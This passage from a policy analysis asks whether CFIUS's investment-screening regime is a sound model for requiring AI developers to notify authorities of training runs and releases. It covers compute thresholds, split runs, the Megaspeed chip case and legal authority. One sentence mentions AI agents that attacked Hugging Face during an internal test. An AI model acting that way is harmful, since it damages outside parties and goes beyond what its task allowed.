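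The meter can show that training is happening, but a compute threshold depends on how much computation the training uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) treats as an open question how tightly such measurements can bound the amount of hidden computation. Because somebody has to install the meter first, the method also works much better for sites that a government already monitors than for sites it has yet to find.

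### Tips from employees

An employee may know of a planned training run before it starts. The EU has a confidential whistleblower tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A public tip led CFIUS to MineOne. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblowers remain useful even when a developer spreads training over many small sites.

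Hundreds of engineers may know about a training run, but perhaps only a few lawyers and managers know whether the company notified the authority, so most of the people who could send a tip may not know that a notice is missing. A published list of notified models, like the one the AI Act provides for, partly solves this, because any engineer can look for the model they are working on. The list helps only after the authority has updated it, which may be months after training began.

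### Model cards and outside estimates

Developers usually publish a new model with a model card, a document describing its abilities, limits and safety tests. A model card can reveal an unreported model, and sometimes the data or hardware used to train it, but only once training is over. Developers of closed models often leave out how much compute they used.

Outsiders can try to estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data. By the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data took about 9 × 10^25 operations. If the parameter and token counts could each be off by a factor of two, the true figure lies between about 2.3 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^26. Even the low end is above 10^25, which is enough to conclude that the developer owed the Commission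 a notice, but the range is too wide to tell whether the run passed 10^26. The calculation also leaves out reinforcement learning, which may be a large part of the total.

Outside estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026 are hard to find, so people outside the developers and the authorities can't yet check compliance with a compute threshold for the most capable models.

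### Unreported releases

A public release is easy to find because the developer wants customers. But an authority that learns of it from the news has missed its chance to test the model before release.

Releases to selected partners are harder to track. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of technology and security companies in spring 2026, European authorities had very little insight into the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had held four or five meetings with the company but had no access to the model. Its powers did not yet apply, though today it could demand access. Because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the Commission at least knew whom to ask. If a developer gave an unannounced model to three partners under confidentiality agreements, the authority would depend on one of them disclosing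 it.

### A run split across ten sites

Suppose the developer divides the 29,000 chips among ten sites belonging to ten cloud companies. Each site has 2,900 chips and draws about 4 MW, so none appears on a list of data centres above 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide, far too many to inspect.

If a developer splits a training run among ten cloud companies, each bills about 8.4 million chip-hours, well below the 28 million that would trigger a report. An agency would see the run only if it collected reports at a lower level and added them together, and the developer could make that harder by booking through ten affiliates with different names. Ownership rules like those that CFIUS uses for related investors would help the agency link the affiliates. A trigger of 2.8 million chip-hours would catch all ten bookings, but it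 would also catch every customer spending more than about $5.6 million.

Chips at each site would probably still pause together, so a power meter might detect the rhythm at all ten sites, but the readings would look like ten modest runs. Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs without regular pauses. Splitting a run slows training, because links between sites are much slower than links inside one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this limit by building chips into small groups with deliberately slow outside connections. That safeguard weakens as developers get better at training across distant sites.

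### A run abroad, and Megaspeed

If an American developer rents the 29,000 chips in Malaysia, it can still have a duty to notify the United States, and also the EU if it sells the model in Europe. A Chinese developer renting the same chips may not have to notify either. The United States would then have to learn of the run from whoever supplied the chips. Commerce's November 2026 rule requires a licence to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, with exemptions for US-based companies and their subsidiaries (Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Commerce can learn from a licence application who wants the chips before they ship, but the application is less likely to identify everyone who will later rent them.

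The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major buyer of Nvidia's chips, shows how long an investigation can take. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chips diverted to China (The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*). In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

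On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence for US exports and are unlikely to get one. It cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Commerce had asked Nvidia for sales records about 18 months earlier, but the government still had not announced who had used the chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

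Megaspeed's structure helps explain the difficulty. The listed companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and include Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex financed Megaspeed through a Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026) put Speedmatrix's assets at about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. At an assumed $40,000 per installed chip, 29,000 chips would cost $1.16 billion, so a company of that size could have housed the example run. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will challenge the listing. The loan alone does not show who used the chips, since Apex could have lent the money without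 being a customer.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs CFIUS, asked whether Nvidia had known its client and suggested that some buyers were "obviously pass-through shell companies" (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). He also complained that Commerce had not yet listed Megaspeed, a delay lawmakers had already criticised. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

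Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. A location check can reveal that a chip has moved to China, but it can't identify a developer in Shanghai who rents time on a chip in Malaysia. Commerce's November rule addresses such rentals, but to enforce it, officials will need to know who the cloud companies' customers are.

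## Does the argument from CFIUS to AI notification hold?

The case for treating CFIUS as a precedent for AI notification depends on four premises: voluntary filing misses important cases, a narrow compulsory duty catches them at a tolerable burden, a search for unfiled cases makes the duty credible, and AI development resembles foreign investment in the respects that made this approach work. If any of these is false, a duty to notify might still be a good idea, but CFIUS would be little reason to adopt one.

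### Who has proposed it

Few people have used CFIUS as a model for overseeing AI. The clearest example is a framework for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published in April 2024. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), archived by AGORA, lists as possible overseers the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a new interagency body "modeled on" CFIUS. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, Romney called the framework a starting point for discussion.

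The senators wanted to copy how CFIUS brings together specialists from several agencies, but they did not mention its mandatory declaration or its search for unfiled deals. Developers would have had to notify the overseer before a training run and obtain a licence before release, and the licence requirement goes further than CFIUS's filing rules. By December the senators had dropped the idea of an interagency committee. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, announced a bill that would create a review office inside the Commerce Department. The senators introduced it on December 19 (U.S. Senate, *S. 5616*, 2024), about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

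Others have looked to other precedents. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the financial industry's self-regulator, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). RAND drew lessons for AI security from seven compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Critics have therefore had little reason to attack the CFIUS comparison directly. The best objections come from debates about CFIUS itself and about government review of AI in general.

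### Voluntary filing misses important cases

The Grindr, MineOne and Jupiter Systems cases show that some parties to sensitive deals did not file, but not how common this was. Emily Kilcrease, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told a congressional commission that the voluntary process had "generally worked well" because investors want safe harbour (Kilcrease (2023), in *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*). Her judgement is informed, but nobody has counted the risky deals that CFIUS missed.

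Kilcrease could be right even though important deals escaped. If 95 of every 100 risky deals reach CFIUS, the system is working well by most standards, but the other five may include one involving a military supplier. The record supports the claim that voluntary filing misses some important cases, but not the claim that it misses many.

The main objection to compulsory AI notification is that developers already give the government access to their models voluntarily. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that this makes compulsory review unnecessary. He points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have given a Commerce Department testing centre access to models before release since 2024, and that many other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026.

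That is good evidence about the best-known developers, but the government already knows who they are. A compulsory notice would add most when a company has never spoken to the testing centre. The existing arrangement also concerns models that developers are preparing to release, so it would not necessarily have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A developer that volunteers gets goodwill and perhaps useful advice, but no legal protection. Voluntary notification probably misses more in AI than it did at CFIUS, though the evidence is one serious incident and some reasoning about incentives.

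### A narrow compulsory duty catches them at a tolerable cost

No published study appears to isolate the effect of compulsory filing at CFIUS, and doing so would be hard because so much else changed at about the same time. FIRRMA also widened CFIUS's jurisdiction and created the short-form declaration, and Treasury then built its search team. Many of the investors who worried CFIUS most were also leaving. By Kilcrease's figures, new Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from $27 billion in 2016 to $15 billion in 2017, before Congress passed FIRRMA, and to $294 million in 2021. With so few Chinese deals left, compulsory filing would have caught few dangerous ones even if it worked perfectly.

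Treasury could test the effect of mandatory filing. When the export licence test replaced the industry list in October 2020, some kinds of deal came under the duty and others left it, so Treasury could compare how often each group filed before and after. The pandemic affected both groups, so it would distort this comparison less than it distorts the yearly totals. Treasury could then check whether any extra filings led to conditions or abandoned deals. Outsiders can't do this well because the law keeps filers' names confidential.

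The evidence for a narrow duty is better. A former CFIUS official told Canadian parliamentarians, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, that the pilot programme brought in many lower-risk deals from countries that raised no concern. CFIUS then limited the duty to deals where the investor's country mattered. The official added that private equity and venture capital funds had complained about the timing, because even 30 days can be a long time in their business.

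The cost per additional filing depends on how many parties would have filed anyway. Suppose each of the 51 compulsory declarations in 2025 cost $50,000 to prepare. If half of the parties would have filed voluntarily, each additional filing cost $100,000. If nine in ten would have, it cost $500,000. Neither figure includes the cost of delay, but both are small compared with the damage one bad acquisition could do. Mandatory filing is good value if the additional filings include a few bad deals, but nobody outside the government knows whether they do. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and America First Investment*, argue for cutting red tape at CFIUS, so the cost of the whole system is still in dispute.

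An AI notice would require little paperwork from developers, and Commerce expected its 2024 proposal to affect no more than 15 companies. Opponents worry more that a notice will turn into a licence. Loesel cites China, which began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then started to withhold approval until a model's answers satisfied them politically. He expects American officials to find it hard to resist using the same leverage.

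China's experience is a fair warning about incentives but a poor guide to what American courts would allow. The filing requirement did not stop development there. More than 700 generative models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare, though that number does not show how many models companies abandoned or changed to get through.

US officials have also pressed OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, although no notification duty was in force. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that favours regulation, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The White House denies that companies need its permission. If the group is even partly right, a notification law with written limits might protect developers more than they are protected now. But a badly written law would give officials another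 way to apply pressure.

### Searching for unfiled cases makes the duty credible

CFIUS has found some missed compulsory filings and made at least five formal findings, but it has announced no fines for them. Its search mostly covers deals that nobody had to file. The former official described the search as a way to keep the filing duty narrow, because CFIUS could bring in risky deals itself and let most others go ahead without filing. The CFIUS record is therefore better evidence that a search can replace a broad filing duty than that a search enforces a narrow one.

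The search also matters because filers don't always tell the truth. In its *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), ITIF asked for stronger procedures against "false flagging" by Chinese investors. A filing duty does little about an investor who hides its nationality, since nationality determines whether it has to file. An AI developer that understates its compute would cause the same problem.

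Buyers fear the search for unfiled deals because it can end in a forced sale. A buyer that Treasury finds can lose the whole business, even if it had no duty to file. An AI agency that discovers a missing notice has no comparable remedy unless it can fine the developer or restrict the model. A similar search would plausibly lead AI developers to notify only if Congress provides a large enough penalty, and how large it must be depends on what developers gain or lose by notifying.

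### How closely AI development resembles a deal

The table compares an ordinary foreign acquisition with the three AI events that a law might require developers to report.

| | Foreign acquisition | Training run | Release over the internet | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What fixes the date | A contract | The developer's plans | The launch | The upload |
| Who else takes part | The other party, often lenders | A cloud company, if the developer rents its chips | Customers | Nobody has to |
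| What officials could undo | Ownership, but not what the buyer has learned | The model, if nobody has copied it | Access | Almost nothing |
| What the filer gains in US law | Safe harbour, if CFIUS clears the deal | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable |

A release over the internet most resembles an acquisition. Publishing a model's weights resembles one least, yet that is when advance notice seems most urgent.

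### What the filer gains

Safe harbour explains why companies file with CFIUS even when they don't have to. A developer that notifies under the EU AI Act takes on extra duties, and no American law gives it protection in return. In a June 2026 proposal, OpenAI said it would accept compulsory evaluation before release, provided that the evaluators could not block the release, but the proposal contains no blanket safe harbour for developers (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

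A safe harbor like the one CFIUS gives cleared deals would be difficult to create for AI models. When CFIUS clears a deal, it knows who the buyer is and what the company makes, and those facts usually change slowly. But people often discover a model's dangers after its release. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026). If an agency had promised on launch day never to intervene, it would have had to break the promise or leave the problem alone.

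Without a reward, the developer compares the cost of notifying with the expected penalty for not notifying. Suppose a notice costs $50,000 to write and carries a one-in-ten chance that officials will ask for a delay costing $50 million. Notifying then costs $5.05 million on average. If the agency would discover half of all missing notices and impose only a penalty, that penalty would have to exceed $10.1 million to make notifying the less expensive choice. If the law convincingly prevented officials from using the notice to delay the model, a penalty of just over $100,000 would be enough.

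These figures are invented, but the calculation shows that limiting what officials can do with a notice can partly substitute for the safe harbour CFIUS offers, by making filing less risky rather than more rewarding. Companies also obey laws for other reasons, such as their reputation and the risk to individual managers, so the real threshold is probably lower.

Congress could also offer smaller rewards. One is federal preemption, which would displace state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI's proposal specified preemption far more fully than it specified thresholds or methods of measurement. A developer might accept a federal notice more willingly if it replaced several state filings. Another reward could be antitrust protection. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements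 that the President has approved, and developers that shared safety information under such an agreement could benefit. But they can get that protection without notifying anyone of a training run, so Congress would have to link the two.

### What officials can undo

A forced sale returns a business to acceptable owners, but it can't erase what the buyer has learned. Similarly, cutting off access to a model that runs on the developer's own computers stops customers from using it, but doesn't delete the malicious code they wrote with it.

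The Center for a New American Security (2023) warned that dangerous models are hard to contain once a company has developed or released them, and those with published weights are the hardest. Export controls are weaker here because they generally do not cover software that its owner has published without restrictions. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, observes that investment controls don't help either, since downloading open software involves no investment. He gives the example of Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that Commerce put on its Entity List in 2021 but could not stop from using American open-source tools.

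CFIUS can still prevent further harm when it finds an unfiled deal three years late. Finding an unreported release of weights even three days late prevents almost nothing, and the agency can only punish the developer. Searching for unfiled cases, which did so much for CFIUS, would therefore have little direct value for open models. This weakens the comparison with CFIUS but strengthens the case for a notice, because the government has much more reason to want warning beforehand when it can't fix a mistake afterwards.

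A notice can be useful even if the agency has no power to stop the release. If a model is about to make it easy to attack a common piece of software, 30 days may be enough for the software's maker to fix the flaw and for hospitals and banks to install the fix. Officials could also ask the developer to wait or to remove a capability. The notice would do less against help with biological weapons, because nobody can build new defences against a pathogen in a month. For that danger, a government serious about the risks of open weights would need the power to refuse a release, and CFIUS's filing duty would be the wrong precedent.

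### When the event happens

Even for an investment, the date that matters to CFIUS can be unclear. Start-ups often raise money through a SAFE, a simple agreement for future equity, in which an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually at the next funding round. Blank Rome's *Is Your SAFE Transaction Safe from CFIUS* (2025) warns that CFIUS may treat the investor as already holding those future rights. Suppose an investor pays on March 31 for shares and a board seat that it will receive in November. If CFIUS counts from the payment, a compulsory filing would have been due by March 1, 30 days earlier.

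AI developers could therefore fairly be expected to accept a few hard cases, as investors do. But the events they would report are usually less clearly defined than investors' deals. A developer can pause a training run, change its data or merge the run with another. Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) add that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so their abilities and risks no longer come only from the models. An agency that watches for one large training run may miss a dangerous combination of models from smaller runs.

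Who decides the date also matters. The buyer and seller write down when a deal will close, and neither can easily change it alone. A developer alone decides whether this week's computation is a new run or part of the last one, and can write its internal records to match. The law can limit this by counting all the compute that goes into a model and requiring an estimate in advance, but the developer would still have no counterparty with a reason to insist on the correct date.

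### Who takes part

CFIUS faces thousands of possible deals a year, between parties it may never have heard of, whereas only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. This makes a notification duty much less burdensome for everyone, but also less necessary, since an official who wants to know about the next model can call 15 companies. A law would add an obligation to answer, the same questions for each company, and a written record of the answers. It would also cover any company the official did not think to call.

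The number of companies will probably grow as training becomes more efficient, so a rule that fits today's industry may not fit a later one. If hundreds of small developers become able to afford models with dangerous capabilities, an agency would need something like Treasury's search for unfiled deals, but would have far fewer public traces to work from.

A deal also has two parties, so a cautious buyer can insist on filing even if the seller would rather not. Floyd also wants to give sellers more to lose by taking back their proceeds if the deal turns out to threaten national security. A developer training on its own chips has no counterparty. The 2024 Senate framework partly made up for this by requiring companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware to report it as well. An agency could then compare the developer's notice with the cloud company's. This resembles CFIUS,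 where two parties must give consistent accounts, but it works only when the developer rents.

### What a notice can reveal

The most important difference between CFIUS review and AI notification may be that the facts CFIUS needs already exist when the parties file. The parties know who owns the buyer and what the US company makes, and the government has intelligence about the buyer and its country. CFIUS can often decide in 30 days because it only has to put these facts together.

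The most important fact about an AI model is what it can do, and that isn't settled before the training run. Even afterwards, officials have to test the model to find out. Kilcrease says CFIUS handles technologies with a well-established military use more easily than emerging ones whose full applications nobody knows. Most new AI models are in the second group.

A notice of a training run can help officials prepare, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe. It is unlikely to bring an answer within a month, as a CFIUS declaration does. Hosted releases by large companies do resemble foreign investments, but training runs resemble them only weakly, and published weights even less.

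### The legal authority

CFIUS gets its powers from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which limits its reviews to deals with a foreign person on one side. When an American-owned company trains a model with its own money, there is no foreign investment to review. Congress can regulate domestic companies, so the obstacle is the statute's wording, not the Constitution's division of powers.

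Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed the laws the government might use to oversee AI without new legislation. They thought CFIUS was unlikely to be used for direct oversight but could help. For example, when a foreign investor buys into a developer, CFIUS might approve the deal on condition that the developer reports its training runs. But the condition would have to address a risk that the investment creates, and a developer could avoid the condition by refusing foreign investment.

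The 2023 order relied on section 705 of the same Act, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. Section 705 requires neither a foreign party nor a national emergency. Commerce had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. In January 2024, the Commerce Secretary described the new use as a survey requiring companies to report "every time they train a new large language model".

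Bullock and colleagues were not convinced by critics who said the Act was only about production. They replied that safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product, and that a 2018 Commerce survey of C-17 aircraft suppliers had examined cybersecurity spending. They were more concerned that the order required reports indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had described an industry at a single point in time. President George H.W. Bush had complained in 1992 that even using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on American businesses. His remark was not binding, but it shows how unusual a permanent reporting duty was.

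Section 705 also expires unless Congress renews it, whereas CFIUS's section 721 has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The Defense Production Act's temporary powers lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then extended them twice, the second time to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A House bill would add five years (Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). An AI reporting duty based on section 705 would have lost its legal basis during the 2025 lapse, while CFIUS kept its own.

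### What Congress would have to add

A lasting duty to notify would need its own statute, covering developers whether or not they have foreign investors. Congress would have to define the event that triggers a notice, set the deadline, name an agency to receive the notices, and let that agency adjust the threshold. Massey proposes writing the national security parts of the 2023 order into law and having a new agency under the Commerce Department administer them. The agency would review its definition of a covered model every year.

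The statute would also need some provisions that CFIUS gained only gradually. One is the power to question a company that has not filed, including about whether it should have. CFIUS obtained that power in full only in December 2024. Others are confidentiality, a penalty large enough to matter to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and a limit on what officials may do with a notice. Congress introduced compulsory filing 43 years after President Ford created the committee.

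An agency that receives AI notifications needs funding as much as legal powers. Massey reports that the committee advising Commerce on emerging technologies had an annual budget of $37,861 under its 2020 charter, and about a third of one employee's time. An agency with those resources could store notices but do little with them.

### Compelled speech

Even under a new statute, a developer could argue that compulsory notice violates the First Amendment's limits on the government's power to make people speak.

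Courts have generally allowed the government to require companies to disclose facts. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that agencies may require reports from companies to check that they are obeying the law. In *Zauderer* (1985), it allowed a state to require factual, uncontroversial statements in advertisements. In 2011, a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's claim that reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission was unconstitutional compelled speech, partly because only the Commission would read the report at that stage. Businesses file tax returns and accident reports under similar rules. A notice that gives the date of a training run, the expected compute and an emergency contact looks much like these.

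The objection is stronger when the government demands an opinion. A California law required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the state those assessments on request. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. A developer could compare that law to a duty to assess how easily its model might help someone build a weapon.

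The government could reasonably reply that preventing an attack is a stronger reason than most for requiring information, and that an assessment of a dangerous tool is not the same as an opinion about offensive content. But a language model's output is text, so a developer could argue that the assessment is about speech. The test results that the 2023 order required fall between fact and opinion, because a score is a fact but choosing and interpreting a test involves judgement. Nobody had sued over the order by July 2024, and Trump revoked it six months later, before any court had ruled on the question.

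Congress could limit the damage from a successful lawsuit by keeping the duty to report plain facts separate from any duty to assess risk. If a court struck down the duty to assess risk, officials would still learn that a training run or release was coming.
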